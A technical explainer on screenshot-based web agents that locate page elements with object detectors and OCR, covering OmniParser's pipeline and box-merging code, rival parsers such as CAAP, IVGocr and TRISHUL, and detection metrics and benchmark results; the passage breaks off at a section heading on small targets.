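# Web agents that find page elements by object detection and text recognition, and how they fail

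## What a web agent can read from a page

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks on websites for a person, such as comparing fares or filling in a form. A language model makes the decisions, and ordinary code moves the mouse and presses the keys. Agents differ in how they present the page to the model. Some give it the page's underlying code as text, while others give it only information from a screenshot. In one family of screenshot agents, an object detector finds the buttons, fields and icons, optical character recognition (OCR) reads the text, and the language model chooses what to click from the resulting list.

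All of them run the same loop. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, write one pass through it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here *g* is the user's goal, *o_t* the observation of the page at step *t*, *m_t* whatever the agent has kept from earlier steps, and *a_t* the next action. The model, π, gives a probability to each possible action. The harness, meaning the code between the model and the browser, carries out the action, takes a new observation and starts again. At each step, the agent can fail at turning the page into something a model can use, deciding what to do, finding where on the screen to act, performing the action, or checking that it had the intended effect.

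In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave their agent, also called WebVoyager, a browser window of 1024 by 768 pixels and at most 15 steps per task. They kept every past thought and action in the model's input but only the three latest observations, because including many old pages can confuse the model.

The model cannot choose an element that is missing from *o_t*, even if a person would plainly see it on the page. The choice of observation therefore limits what the whole agent can do.

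### What the browser holds

When a browser receives a page's HTML, it parses the text into a tree, the Document Object Model or DOM, and displays the page from that tree. Every element and every piece of text is a node. According to MDN's reference page *Document Object Model (DOM)*, scripts can change the tree's structure, style and content while the page is open, so the DOM a minute after loading may differ greatly from the HTML that the server sent.

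The browser also uses the DOM to build an accessibility tree for screen readers and similar software. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties for each object in the tree: name, description, role (such as button or list) and state (such as checked or collapsed). The tree omits colors, spacing and most decorative nodes. In *The Accessibility Tree*, Boxhall, Gash and Kearney compare the result to a 1990s web page with a few images, lots of links, and perhaps a field and a button.

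An agent can also read the page's pixels. The browser works out a position for each element and paints the page into a window. The part visible at a given moment is the viewport (strictly the "visual viewport", in MDN's *Visual viewport*, since zooming in on a phone shrinks it further). In a window 768 pixels tall, less than a fifth of a 4,000-pixel-tall page is visible, and an ordinary screenshot contains only that part.

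Here is one "Search" button in all three forms, with made-up coordinates:

```
HTML                 <button>Search</button>
Accessibility node   role: button    name: Search    state: focusable
Pixels               blue rectangle from (880, 24) to (960, 60), white lettering
```

The first two lines follow a worked example in the Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree*, where the button reads "Post Comment". The HTML gives the exact text and the type of element, and the surrounding DOM shows which form the button belongs to. The markup alone doesn't give the button's position or size, which a program has to get from the browser's layout engine. The accessibility node is the shortest of the three and the easiest for a language model to read, but it drops most of the visual arrangement. For example, when a dialog opens over a page, the tree lists the dialog's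 buttons together with the buttons it covers. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a method for shortening such trees, includes a step to detect dialogs because agents may otherwise pick an element they cannot reach.

A screenshot shows where a "Search" button is, how big it is and whether a cookie banner covers it. But the screenshot stores the word "Search" as pixels, so the agent needs text recognition to read it. The image also has no label identifying the blue rectangle as a button, so the agent has to distinguish it from decoration by its appearance.

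A small change to the button can remove information from one view of the page and leave another intact. If the designer replaces the word with a magnifying glass and puts "Search" in an `aria-label`, an HTML attribute for assistive software, OCR has no text to read. The accessibility node stays the same, because an accessible name may come from an invisible text alternative, as the W3C, the web's standards body, notes in *Important Terms* (2014). If the designer instead keeps the word but builds the button from a `div`, a generic container, styled to look right, the pixels stay the same but the accessibility tree loses the button role. Boxhall and colleagues use such a button as their example of markup that leaves a screen reader with no way to identify the control.

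An element's position also affects what a screenshot agent can read. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three kinds of website in six versions each, imitating different eras of web design. Some early versions have the search box at the bottom of the page. If the page is long, the box is in the DOM from the start, but a screenshot agent has to scroll and take another screenshot before it can select it.

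### From an image to a click

An agent that has only pixels needs a substitute for the missing structure before it can click. An object detector is a vision model that takes an image and returns, for each object it finds, a bounding box (the rectangle around the object, in pixel coordinates), a class label and a confidence score. For the button above, a good detector might return "button, 0.91, (880, 24) to (960, 60)". Most detectors for interfaces come from a family called YOLO. In *TargetFinder*, Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues (2026) trained several YOLO detectors on 520 screenshots with six classes of element, including buttons, text inputs, sliders and links. The screenshots had 73 elements on average and 252 at most.

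OCR returns the characters it finds, their positions, and usually a confidence score. An agent can combine this with the object detection results to find, for example, a button-like rectangle with the word "Search" inside it.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a detected box fits the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector misses the left 20 pixels of the Search button, the IoU is 60/80, or 0.75. A click at the center of the detected box, (930, 42), still lands on the button, so detection scores are related to click accuracy but don't measure it directly.

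Grounding means matching an intended action, such as "click Search", to the right place on the screen. A text-only model can do this using the list of boxes and words. More often, the model is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input.

### Four designs that look alike

"Vision-based" is a loose label that covers web agents with quite different weaknesses. They differ in where the candidate elements come from and how the model specifies which one to act on.

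| Design | What the model receives | Its answer for "click Search" | Needs the page's code while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector plus OCR | A list of boxes and texts found in the pixels, usually with a numbered screenshot | Box 14 | No |
| Numbered boxes from the DOM | A screenshot with boxes drawn around the page's own elements | Box 14 | Yes |
| Direct pointing | A plain screenshot | (920, 42) | No |
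| DOM or accessibility tree only | Text | Element 14 | Yes |

People confuse the top two rows with each other most often, because both can use set-of-marks, which means drawing numbered boxes on a screenshot so that a model can name an element by number. The practice became popular because early VLMs were bad at giving coordinates. In *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) note that GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, could not produce the exact position of a button. It did much better when it only had to choose a box.

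WebVoyager is known as a screenshot agent, and screenshots are its main input, but it does not use an object detector. Instead, it runs a JavaScript tool, GPT-4V-Act, inside the page. The tool picks out interactive elements by type and draws a border around each, with a number in the top left corner. All the markings are black because using several colors lowered the success rate. Along with the screenshot, the model receives each element's text, its type and sometimes its `aria-label`. WebVoyager can therefore identify the icon-only Search button, whose name is in the HTML, but it might miss the `div` styled as a button, because a rule based on element type can pass over it. DOM agents have the same strengths and weaknesses. If a page were one large picture of a form, the tool would find no fields to number.

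OmniParser, the screen parser that Lu and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses a detector and OCR to produce a similar numbered screenshot. Because it works from pixels alone, it would have a fair chance of reading a form that appears on the page only as an image.

Direct-pointing models are VLMs trained to output click coordinates without using labeled boxes. Bai and colleagues name UGround, Aguvis and UI-TARS among the systems that work from screenshots without a full DOM. *UI-E2I-Synth* (2025), a project on training models for grounding, includes prompts for both choosing a box and pointing to coordinates. The OmniParser prompt supplies a screenshot with labeled boxes and a list of their contents, and asks which label to operate on. The prompt for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, supplies a bare screenshot and asks for one line of Python with coordinates that the model must work out. An agent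 that chooses from a list can fail because the right box is missing, while one that works out coordinates can miss the button by thirty pixels.

Agents at the other end work from text. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to tell web agents apart by their traffic and behavior, puts the open-source framework Browser Use in this group because it parses the HTML. The study classes OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Claude and Gemini as vision-based. It classes WebSurfer, part of Microsoft's AutoGen framework, as an accessibility-tree agent, but WebSurfer also uses a set of marks, so it falls between the second and fourth rows of the table above. Hybrids like this are common enough that builders do better to check where an agent's boxes come from than to rely on its label.

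Kang and colleagues also built test pages that can show from an agent's behavior whether it reads the HTML. One is a quiz whose answer buttons have HTML labels that don't match their visible text. Another has a button that appears only while the mouse hovers over a panel, so an agent that goes straight to the button has probably read the HTML.

### Why give up the page's code

An agent that works from pixels instead of the page's code gives up exact text, exact positions and everything below the viewport. It has little reason to do so on a well-built website. The argument for using pixels depends on software where the code is missing or misleading.

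Canvas applications are the clearest example. A canvas is an HTML element on which a script draws. MDN's *&lt;canvas&gt;* describes it as "just a bitmap", with no information about the objects drawn on it. A drawing program or a map may put dozens of controls on one canvas, and the DOM will contain a single node for all of them. Google (2021) announced that Google Docs would move from HTML to canvas rendering, and warned that browser extensions that relied on the old HTML might stop working. Google also promised that screen readers would keep working. An agent that reads the accessibility tree may therefore keep working after a change that breaks one that reads the DOM, provided the developer has done the extra work of making the canvas accessible.

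A web agent has less to fall back on when a browser tab shows a remote desktop. The tab receives the desktop as a stream of images, so the local DOM describes the page around the images but nothing inside them.

Poor markup may be a weaker argument for visual detection on the web than it first appears. Ben Akouche and colleagues collect figures from earlier studies that tried to locate click targets through accessibility interfaces. One obtained about 22% of the possible target boundaries on Mac OS X and Linux, and another found 74% of on-screen targets on Windows. These low figures concern desktop programs. Akouche and colleagues expect high accuracy in browsers, where the layout engine exposes positions directly. Websites do have fake buttons and unlabeled icons, but the desktop figures are little evidence of how common they are.

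Another drawback of the DOM is its length. Bai and colleagues cite an agent whose raw DOM input could reach 800,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. But they also cite a pruning method that cuts more than 500 candidate elements to fewer than 20, so engineering can shorten the input. The DOM may also include text that the site hides from human visitors, whereas a screenshot agent works from roughly what its user would see.

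The remaining argument for screenshots is uniformity, since every program with a screen can produce one. This probably explains most of the interest in them. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across desktop, mobile and web, supports accessibility trees but uses screenshots alone for its main results, because some applications may not supply clean structural data. Lu and colleagues made the same complaint about set-of-marks in 2024, since relying on boxes from HTML confines an agent to the browser. Uniformity matters much less for an agent that never leaves the browser.

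### From Prefab to OmniParser

Researchers in human-computer interaction were recovering widgets (buttons, menus, sliders) from pixels before language-model agents existed. They wanted to improve programs whose code they could not change. One such system, Prefab, matched the screen against visual prototypes of widgets that people had built by hand. Its developers used it to run the Bubble Cursor, a pointer that makes small targets easier to hit, across an entire desktop. In 2011 they extended it to recover the hierarchy of an interface as well, "like a DOM for a web page".

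Hand-made prototypes cover only the widgets someone has described. *Reverse Engineering Mobile Application User Interfaces With REMAUI* (Nguyen and Csallner, 2015) presents a program that used general image processing instead. REMAUI was meant to turn a designer's drawing of a phone screen into working code. It ran OCR to find words and edge detection to find the outlines of everything else, then merged the two sets of boxes and looked for repeated items such as list entries. In tests on 488 screenshots from more than 100 apps, it took an average of 9 seconds per screenshot.

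Much of the work on REMAUI went into correcting the output of its OCR engine, Tesseract, which found all the words in one sample screen but also identified the contacts' photographs as words. REMAUI applied six rules to remove such false words. One dropped any candidate with a confidence of 0.4 or less, and another dropped candidates whose area did not fit the text they supposedly contained.

Neural object detectors later replaced much of this hand-tuning, but they need labeled examples, which take a lot of work to produce when one desktop screenshot can hold more than 200 widgets. For OmniParser, Lu and colleagues avoided this work by taking the boxes for their 67,000 training screenshots from the DOM of popular web pages. OmniParser doesn't use a page's code when it runs, but its detector learned what a clickable element looks like from labels derived from such code. Lu and colleagues describe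 its output, a structured list of the elements on the screen that is passed to a language model, as "DOM-like", much as Prefab's developers had described theirs thirteen years before.

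## Turning a screenshot into a numbered list of elements

A screen parser turns a screenshot into a list of elements, with a box for each one, any text on it and usually a short description. A vision-language model could in principle work from the screenshot alone. Lu and colleagues built OmniParser because GPT-4V did poorly when it had to work out what every icon meant and choose one in the same call. OmniParser uses small specialized models to read the screen, so the vision-language model only has to choose an element.

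For each screenshot, a detector draws boxes around whatever looks clickable, and OCR draws boxes around text. Ordinary code merges the two sets and numbers the remaining boxes. A captioning model then writes a phrase for each box that has no text. The language model receives the numbered screenshot and the list, and outputs a box number. The harness then clicks the center of that box.

### A detector that learned from the DOM

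The detector is a YOLOv8 model trained on screenshots labeled with boxes from each page's DOM. Lu and colleagues sampled 100,000 addresses of popular pages from ClueWeb22, a large crawl of the web, and adapted WebSurfer's code to extract the boxes. This produced 66,990 labeled screenshots. They used 63,641 for training and the rest for validation.

The detector's output gives little information about what type of element each box contains. Hugging Face's *omniparser icon detect mlx*, a third-party conversion of a later OmniParser detector to run on Apple computers, lists a single class, "icon". Links, checkboxes and text fields are all labeled as icons, so the language model has to use the text, the caption or the picture to work out what it can do with each one.

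OmniParser runs without the DOM, but its detector learned to recognize as clickable roughly whatever the extraction code had picked out of the web pages in its training data. Controls drawn on a canvas have no DOM nodes of their own, so they got no boxes. Detector training normally treats anything without a box as background, so a zoom button on a canvas map would have been an example of what to ignore. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of recorded desktop work, lists the same weakness in datasets built from DOM trees and provides boxes that people have checked by hand.

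This is a problem because canvas applications are the best argument for working from pixels. Its effect may be limited, since a button on a canvas often looks like any other button. The detector also helps on screens unlike those it was trained on. The ScreenSpot benchmark tests whether a model can find the element an instruction refers to, using more than 600 screenshots from phones, computers and websites. When Lu and colleagues replaced a general-purpose detector with their web-trained one, accuracy on desktop icons rose from 44.9% to 63.6%. The desktop screenshots show ordinary Windows and macOS programs, though, so this result is only indirect evidence about canvas applications in a browser.

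### When a button and its label are two boxes

OCR finds words whether or not they are on a button, and the detector doesn't recognize text, so a button with a word on it usually produces two boxes. Lu and colleagues write that they remove boxes with more than 90% overlap, but they don't define overlap, and the definition determines which boxes are removed.

Suppose the detector finds a "Continue" button from (600, 300) to (700, 340), and OCR finds the word from (620, 310) to (680, 330). The button's area is 100 × 40 = 4,000 square pixels and the text's is 60 × 20 = 1,200. The text lies wholly inside the button, so the shared area is also 1,200, and

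$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1200}{4000 + 1200 - 1200} = 0.30$$

By this measure the two boxes overlap by far less than 90%, so both would stay. But a measure based on containment would merge them, because all of the text is inside the button.

A copy of OmniParser's released code on Hugging Face settles which measure it uses. The code has a function named `IoU`, but the function returns the largest of three numbers:

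$$\max\left(\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},\ \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|},\ \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}\right)$$

The result for the Continue button is 1.0. The file contains two versions of the merging step. The older version uses this function to compare text with buttons. The parser calls the newer version, which instead checks whether more than 80% of the text box lies inside the detected box.

| Merging rule | Value for this pair | What stays in the list |
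|---|---|---|
| True IoU above 0.9 | 0.30 | Both boxes |
| Older function in the code | 1.0 | The text box only |
| Newer function in the code | 1.0 | The button box, with "Continue" attached |

The click goes to (650, 320) in every case, because the word is in the middle of the button. But keeping both boxes would give the model two entries for one button, and the captioning model would have to describe the one without text.

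The choice of rule matters more when the detector draws too large a box. Suppose it draws one box around a whole cookie notice and misses the "Accept" link inside. The newer function attaches all of the notice's text to the large box, so the click lands in the middle of the notice, probably on a paragraph. The older function drops the large box and keeps a separate box for "Accept". On an ordinary button, however, the older function discards the evidence that the detector found something clickable.

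The code also uses containment to choose between two detected boxes, keeping the smaller one. If the detector finds a product card and an "Add to cart" button inside it, the code drops the card from the list. Builders usually want this. But if clicking anywhere on the card opens the product page, the agent can now open that page only by clicking text or a picture on the card that has its own box.

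The 90% figure is also a setting. It is the default in the code, but OmniParser's demonstration notebook uses 70%, and *microsoft/omniparser-v2*, a version hosted on Replicate, defaults to 10%. In the newer function, this setting affects only pairs of detected boxes, since the 80% rule for text is fixed, so the Continue button comes out the same under all three values. But if the hosted version uses the same function, it could drop the larger of two neighboring buttons whose boxes overlap slightly. Anyone who finds a button missing from the list should check this setting before retraining the detector.

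### What the list contains

Many buttons have no text for OCR to find. For these, Lu and colleagues used BLIP-2, an image-captioning model. The original BLIP-2 tended to describe an icon's shape and color, but an agent needs to know what the icon does. They therefore had GPT-4o write one sentence on what the icon in each cropped image probably did, or state that the image was not an icon. They fine-tuned BLIP-2 on the resulting 7,185 pairs of images and descriptions.

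The captioning model receives only the crop, without its surroundings, which makes some icons ambiguous. Three dots, for example, may mean "more" or "loading". The released code also resizes each crop to 64 by 64 pixels whatever its original shape, which badly squashes a long, thin toolbar.

The demonstration notebook shows a complete list for a screenshot of Microsoft Word, 1,919 by 1,079 pixels. The detector returned 115 boxes. After merging with the OCR results, the list had 126 elements, of which 49 had text and 77 needed captions. Here are some of its entries:

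| Number | Content | Source of the content | Marked interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | O Search | OCR | No |
| 3 | File | OCR | No |
| 97 | PowerPoint | Caption | Yes |
| 122 | Paragraph Options | Caption | Yes |
| 123 | a blank space. | Caption | Yes |
| 124 | Paragraph Options | Caption | Yes |
| 125 | M0,0L9,0 4.5,5z | Caption | Yes |

The "O" in "O Search" is probably a magnifying glass icon that OCR misread as a letter. The last caption looks like code for drawing the small downward triangle that web pages use as a menu arrow, perhaps because the captioning model's training data included some page markup. Two boxes have the caption "Paragraph Options", and the agent's model can tell them apart only from the picture.

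The "interactive" column is the most likely to mislead a developer. "File" is a tab that opens a menu in Word, yet the list marks it as not interactive. The code marks everything the detector found as interactive, and any text that OCR found outside a detected box as not interactive. A harness that shortened the list by dropping the non-interactive entries would remove Word's File and Home tabs.

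The list includes "a blank space" because the notebook keeps every box that the detector scores at 0.05 confidence or higher. Such a low threshold makes sense for an agent, because the language model can only choose buttons that are in the list and can ignore useless entries.

The list gives positions as fractions of the image's width and height, which the harness has to convert to pixels. The PowerPoint icon runs from 0.654 to 0.671 across and from 0.965 to 0.997 down, so its center is at about (1271, 1058). The elements aren't numbered in visual order, because the code places every element that has text ahead of those that need captions. One new piece of text can shift all the numbers after it, so the model can't safely reuse a number from an earlier screenshot.

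OmniParser places each number next to its box and tries to keep it from covering other boxes. A comment in the code recommends a text scale of 0.8 for phone and web screens but 0.3 for desktop programs, presumably because large numbers would still hide too much there.

### Choosing a number

GPT-4V is prompted to write a brief analysis and then give a box number in a fixed format, which the harness can extract with a simple pattern match.

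To find out whether the list helps, Lu and colleagues made SeeAssign, a set of 112 tasks such as "click on the minimize button", each with a screenshot marked by OmniParser. They made sure that the right element had a box in every task, so SeeAssign tests only whether a model can match a description to a number. They ran GPT-4V once with the marked screenshot alone and once with the list as well.

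| Boxes on the screen | Screenshot alone | Screenshot and list |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.913 | 1.000 |
| 10 to 40 | 0.692 | 0.949 |
| More than 40 | 0.620 | 0.900 |
| All 112 tasks | 0.705 | 0.938 |

Counted in tasks, GPT-4V went from 79 right answers without the list to 105 with it. The scores fit a split of 23 easy, 39 medium and 50 hard tasks, so the gain in the top row comes from only two tasks, which GPT-4V got wrong without the list and right with it. The gain on crowded screens, from 31 right answers to 45, is much more solid. With set-of-marks, the model doesn't have to give coordinates, but on a crowded screen it has to read small numbers and match each to the right box. The list lets it use the words to identify elements as well. A real web page can easily have more than 40 elements, so the third row is the most relevant to a web agent.

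ScreenSpot tests the whole pipeline, including whether the detector finds the element at all. GPT-4V scored 16.2% when it had to give coordinates on its own. With boxes from Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a written description, it scored 58.4%. Adding the texts and captions raised this to 68.7%, and replacing Grounding DINO with the detector trained on web pages raised it to 73.0%. Most of the improvement came from having boxes to choose from, and the texts and captions added more than the better detector did. These results are from 2024 and used a model that couldn't point accurately, so they are weak evidence of how much a parser would help a current model.

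On websites, the new detector raised accuracy on icons from 45.1% to 51.0% but lowered it on text from 83.0% to 81.3%. This is consistent with OCR already supplying a box for most text.

The captions were probably better in both tests than they would be on an unfamiliar website, because the captioning model had trained on icons from the same screens. Lu and colleagues took the icons for their captioning data from ScreenSpot's screenshots, and SeeAssign's screenshots also come from ScreenSpot. However, the model had not seen the tests' instructions or answers, and much of the gain must come from OCR text, which needed no such training.

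An outside test suggests that the parser helps despite this objection, though perhaps by less. In *TRISHUL*, Singh, Singh and Khanna (2025) compared OmniParser with their own competing parser. They couldn't reproduce OmniParser's published ScreenSpot score from the public code and weights, getting 66.9% with GPT-4V instead of 73.0%. The largest shortfall was on website icons, where they measured 27.1% against the published 51.0%. On 103 tasks from VisualWebBench, a separate set of web pages, GPT-4V scored 6.0% alone and 58.3% with OmniParser.

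Singh and colleagues also list a score of 72.6% for OmniParser with GPT-4o, but the row was probably copied and shouldn't count as an independent replication. All six category scores behind it match, to the decimal, those that Lu and colleagues published for GPT-4V, and a different model would be very unlikely to reproduce all six.

### Later versions

Microsoft kept developing the parser after the paper. Version 1.5, released in November 2024, improved detection of small icons and added the "interactive" value to the output, according to the project's README (mirrored on GitLink).

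Version 2 followed in February 2025. In *OmniParser V2*, Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues describe larger training sets for the detector and the captions. They also made the captioning model's input images smaller, which cut the parser's running time by 60%. Microsoft's model card lists average times per screenshot of 0.6 seconds on an A100, a data-center GPU, and 0.8 seconds on a 4090, a consumer card. It also lists Florence-2, another small vision model, as the captioning model in place of BLIP-2.

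With GPT-4o choosing the box, version 2 scored 39.6% on ScreenSpot Pro, a harder benchmark with high-resolution screens and tiny targets. GPT-4o alone scored 0.8%. The parser greatly improved the accuracy of a model that was bad at pointing, but more than half of the clicks still missed.

In the demonstration notebook, the detector took about 6 milliseconds on the Word screenshot, OCR took 0.35 seconds, and everything else, including the captions, took 0.47 seconds. A faster detector would therefore save almost no time. An agent could save more by captioning only the elements that have changed since the last screenshot. Bai and colleagues count the two additional models as part of this design's overhead, and the agent runs them at every step before the language model starts.

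Sources disagree about which detector version 2 uses. Microsoft's model card lists YOLOv8, but in the conversion for Apple computers the same weights are labeled YOLO11m, a later model in the family. Both come from the company Ultralytics under the AGPL, so anyone who builds a network service on either must offer its users the source code. In July 2026 the project added a detector based on YOLOv9-E, using an implementation under the much more permissive MIT license. This may be the most important change since version 2 for companies that want to sell closed-source products.

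### Other ways to build the list

Other parsers divide the work differently from OmniParser. CAAP (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024), built at Samsung SDS, uses a second vision model to read every element, so it has no separate OCR. *Visual Grounding Methods for Efficient Interaction with Desktop Graphical User Interfaces* (Ettifouri, López Espejel and colleagues, 2024) presents IVGocr, which is designed for desktop programs and has no captions. TRISHUL, the parser by Singh and colleagues, needs no training.

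| System | Finds the boxes | Reads and describes them | Chooses the element |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniParser | YOLOv8, trained on about 64,000 web screenshots | OCR, plus captions for boxes without text | VLM with marked screenshot and list |
| CAAP | YOLO, trained on 1,760 screenshots for one benchmark | Pix2Struct, an image-to-text model | GPT-4 with the list only |
| IVGocr | YOLOv8, trained on 1,264 desktop screenshots | OCR, plus the nearest text on each side | GPT-3.5 Turbo with the list only |
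| TRISHUL | Segment Anything, without further training | OCR, plus descriptions by a VLM | VLM, first a region and then an element |

CAAP and IVGocr send the language model no picture, so it can't use anything the parser leaves out. CAAP makes up for this with a detailed list. Its YOLO detector supplies only the boxes. CAAP then outlines one element at a time, darkens the rest of the screenshot, and uses Pix2Struct to generate the element's type, text and state. For example, an entry may describe a button centered at (50, 162) with the text "Submit" that is not focused. A checkbox's entry includes whether it is checked. OmniParser's list has no such field, so the language model must determine this from the picture. Because CAAP darkens the surroundings instead of cropping them away, Pix2Struct can also use what is next to the element, which OmniParser's captioning model can't.

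CAAP completed 94.5% of its attempts on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks such as filling in a form or forwarding an email, after two people had spent 10 hours labeling screenshots. But the 73 tasks used suited the parser, because Kim and colleagues left out those with elements it couldn't recognize, those that depended on color and those that didn't fit on the 160-by-210-pixel screen.

Their second test was closer to real use and took place in WebShop, a simulated store with over a million real products. CAAP averaged 62.3 points out of 100, compared with 82.1 for people and 46.7 for Pix2Act, an earlier agent that also used only images. For this test, Kim and colleagues used Selenium, a tool for controlling browsers, to collect 300 labeled screenshots automatically. As with OmniParser, the training labels came from the browser. This is an easy way to adapt a parser to a particular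 website, provided the site has usable code during training.

IVGocr shows the limits of a parser that relies on text. Its detector distinguishes 14 types of element, and its code matches each detected box with the words OCR finds there. A checkbox or an empty field has no words inside it, so each entry in the list also includes the nearest text above, below, left and right. GPT-3.5 Turbo first reduces an instruction to a type and a role, so "Please type John in the name field" becomes a text field with the role "name". A second call then picks the best match from the list.

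Even with the neighboring text, IVGocr got only 38.75% of Ettifouri and colleagues' 2,464 test instructions right, including 3.12% for checkboxes and 10.99% for radio buttons. An answer counted as right if the center of the chosen box fell inside the true element. A model they trained to locate the element directly from the instruction and the screenshot got 79.24%, but it had a considerable advantage because it had trained on more than 50,000 examples from the same collection as the test. On ScreenSpot's desktop screenshots, which neither system had trained on, the gap was smaller, with IVGocr at 40.7% and the direct model at 47.2%. IVGocr's low score for checkboxes is harder to explain away, because the direct model got 49.69% on them. Ettifouri and colleagues attribute IVGocr's weakness to its dependence on text, which leaves it unable to identify icons accurately.

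Singh and colleagues avoided collecting labeled screenshots by using Segment Anything, a general model that outlines objects in any image. Their system, TRISHUL, treats the small boxes it gets from this model as candidate elements and the large ones as candidate regions, such as menus or sidebars. Each region's score rises with the number of elements inside it and falls with its area and the number of elements its border cuts through. For example, a box that encloses a sidebar of ten links scores higher than one that cuts through a row of buttons.

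A VLM then describes each element with its neighbors in view, so an icon beside the word "Downloads" can get a description that uses that word. The VLM first picks a region, then an element inside it, and can't recover if it picks the wrong region. On ScreenSpot, GPT-4o chose the right region 93% of the time and GPT-4V 82%.

With GPT-4V, TRISHUL scored 61.9% on ScreenSpot, five points below OmniParser in the same experiments, but beat it on VisualWebBench, 68.0% to 58.3%. TRISHUL was weakest on desktop icons, where it scored 32.8% against OmniParser's 60.0%. Training a detector seems to help most with small pictures without words. Context helps too, since replacing OmniParser's captions with TRISHUL's descriptions raised OmniParser's ScreenSpot score with GPT-4V from 66.9% to 69.5%. But TRISHUL is slower, because it has to call a large model at least three times for a single click, to describe,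 to choose a region and to choose an element. On a page that is still changing, each call makes it more likely that the screenshot will be out of date by the time the agent clicks.

All four systems find boxes and read text in separate steps. In 2024, Lu and colleagues planned to combine OCR and detection in one model, so that it could learn which pieces of text are links. *ScreenParse* (2026) describes such a parser, in which a small language model with 165 million parameters takes the encoded screenshot and lists every visible element with its type, position and text. A button and its label are therefore a single entry, and no overlap rule is needed to match them. But the model writes its list piece by piece, so a crowded page takes longer to parse than a simple one, whereas a YOLO detector finds all its boxes in a single pass.

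## What the detector and the text reader get wrong

An agent that chooses from a numbered list of page elements depends on the parser that produces the list. Even when the page isn't changing, the parser may miss a button, list a decoration as a button, draw a box around too much, misread a word or an icon, or give several controls the same description. Some of these errors make a step impossible and others hardly matter, but standard detection scores don't distinguish between them.

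### Box scores and clicks

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with reference boxes around the real elements. A detected box is correct if its IoU with a reference box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. Three scores follow from the counts:

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}
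$$

*TP* (true positives) is the number of correct boxes, *FP* (false positives) is the number of boxes that match no element, and *FN* (false negatives) is the number of elements the detector missed.

Suppose a page has 40 elements. One detector returns 50 boxes, 36 of them correct, for a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.80. Another returns 32 boxes, all correct, for a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. The second detector has the better F1, but it leaves eight elements off the agent's list, while the first leaves off four. Since the language model can ignore a useless box, recall matters more than F1 for an agent that works from such a list.

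Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes a detector's precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the element classes. mAP@0.5 counts a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. An agent runs at a single confidence threshold, so its builder learns more from the recall at that threshold than from mAP.

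An agent that clicks the center of a detected box doesn't need the box to fit tightly. Suppose the detector draws a box around an 80-by-36-pixel Search button with 20 pixels to spare on every side. The box measures 120 by 76 pixels, so the IoU is 2,880/9,120, or 0.32. At a threshold of 0.5, this counts as both a missed button and a false box, even though the click would land at the center of the button.

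If a detected box has an IoU above 0.5 with the real element, a click at the box's center will land on the element, unless something smaller lies on top of it at that point. If the center were outside the element, at most half of the box could overlap it, and the IoU couldn't exceed 0.5.

*DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026), a project on training data for desktop agents, used two scores that differ in how closely detected boxes must fit an element. "Center-hit F1" counts an element as found if the center of some detected box falls on it. "Group F1" also requires the boxes assigned to the element to cover at least half of it, with no more than half of their area outside it. On the same screenshots, OmniParser v2's detector got 86.2% on center-hit F1 but 58.6% on group F1. The two scores otherwise count in the same way, so the whole gap comes from boxes that are the wrong size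 or slightly out of place.

The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because a box around an entire toolbar counts as a hit on whichever button is in the middle. The model could not tell from the agent's list that choosing this box presses that button.

### Missed elements

The tests of TargetFinder, the set of YOLO detectors trained on 520 screenshots, give a good idea of how many elements a detector misses, because people corrected or drew the reference boxes by hand. Ben Akouche and colleagues built TargetFinder to help people point with a mouse. The screenshots come in equal parts from Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and websites, and the researchers used 52 of them for the final test. They also ran OmniParser's later detector and their own reconstruction of REMAUI for comparison.

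| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | mAP@0.5 | mAP@0.5:0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TargetFinder | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.697 |
| OmniParser, without OCR | 0.753 | 0.651 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.391 |
| REMAUI | 0.430 | 0.484 | 0.455 | n/a | n/a |

On a screen with 73 elements, the average in this collection, TargetFinder would miss about 12 and OmniParser's detector about 25. OmniParser's score also falls steeply under the stricter form of mAP, which suggests that many of its boxes are accurate enough to click but fit the elements loosely.

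TargetFinder had an advantage because its training screenshots came from the same collection and followed the same labeling rules as the test. Ben Akouche and colleagues attribute OmniParser's weaker result to its training on web pages alone, with automatic labels that nobody seems to have checked. People don't fully agree on what counts as an element. When three other people relabeled 15 of the screenshots under the same rules, their average F1 against the original labels was 0.933, not far above TargetFinder's 0.885.

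A detector's recall can drop sharply on an unfamiliar visual style. A version of TargetFinder trained only on macOS screenshots found 93% of the elements on other macOS screens but 38% on Windows. The version trained on Windows did better on macOS (71%) than on Windows (64%), so the Windows screens were probably harder. Each version was trained on only about 100 screenshots, and a larger training set would reduce the effect. Still, recall measured on well-known websites is a poor guide to recall on an old booking system with gray beveled buttons. On 71 screenshots of older software, the full TargetFinder model's recall fell from 84% to 67%.

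### Why small targets disappear

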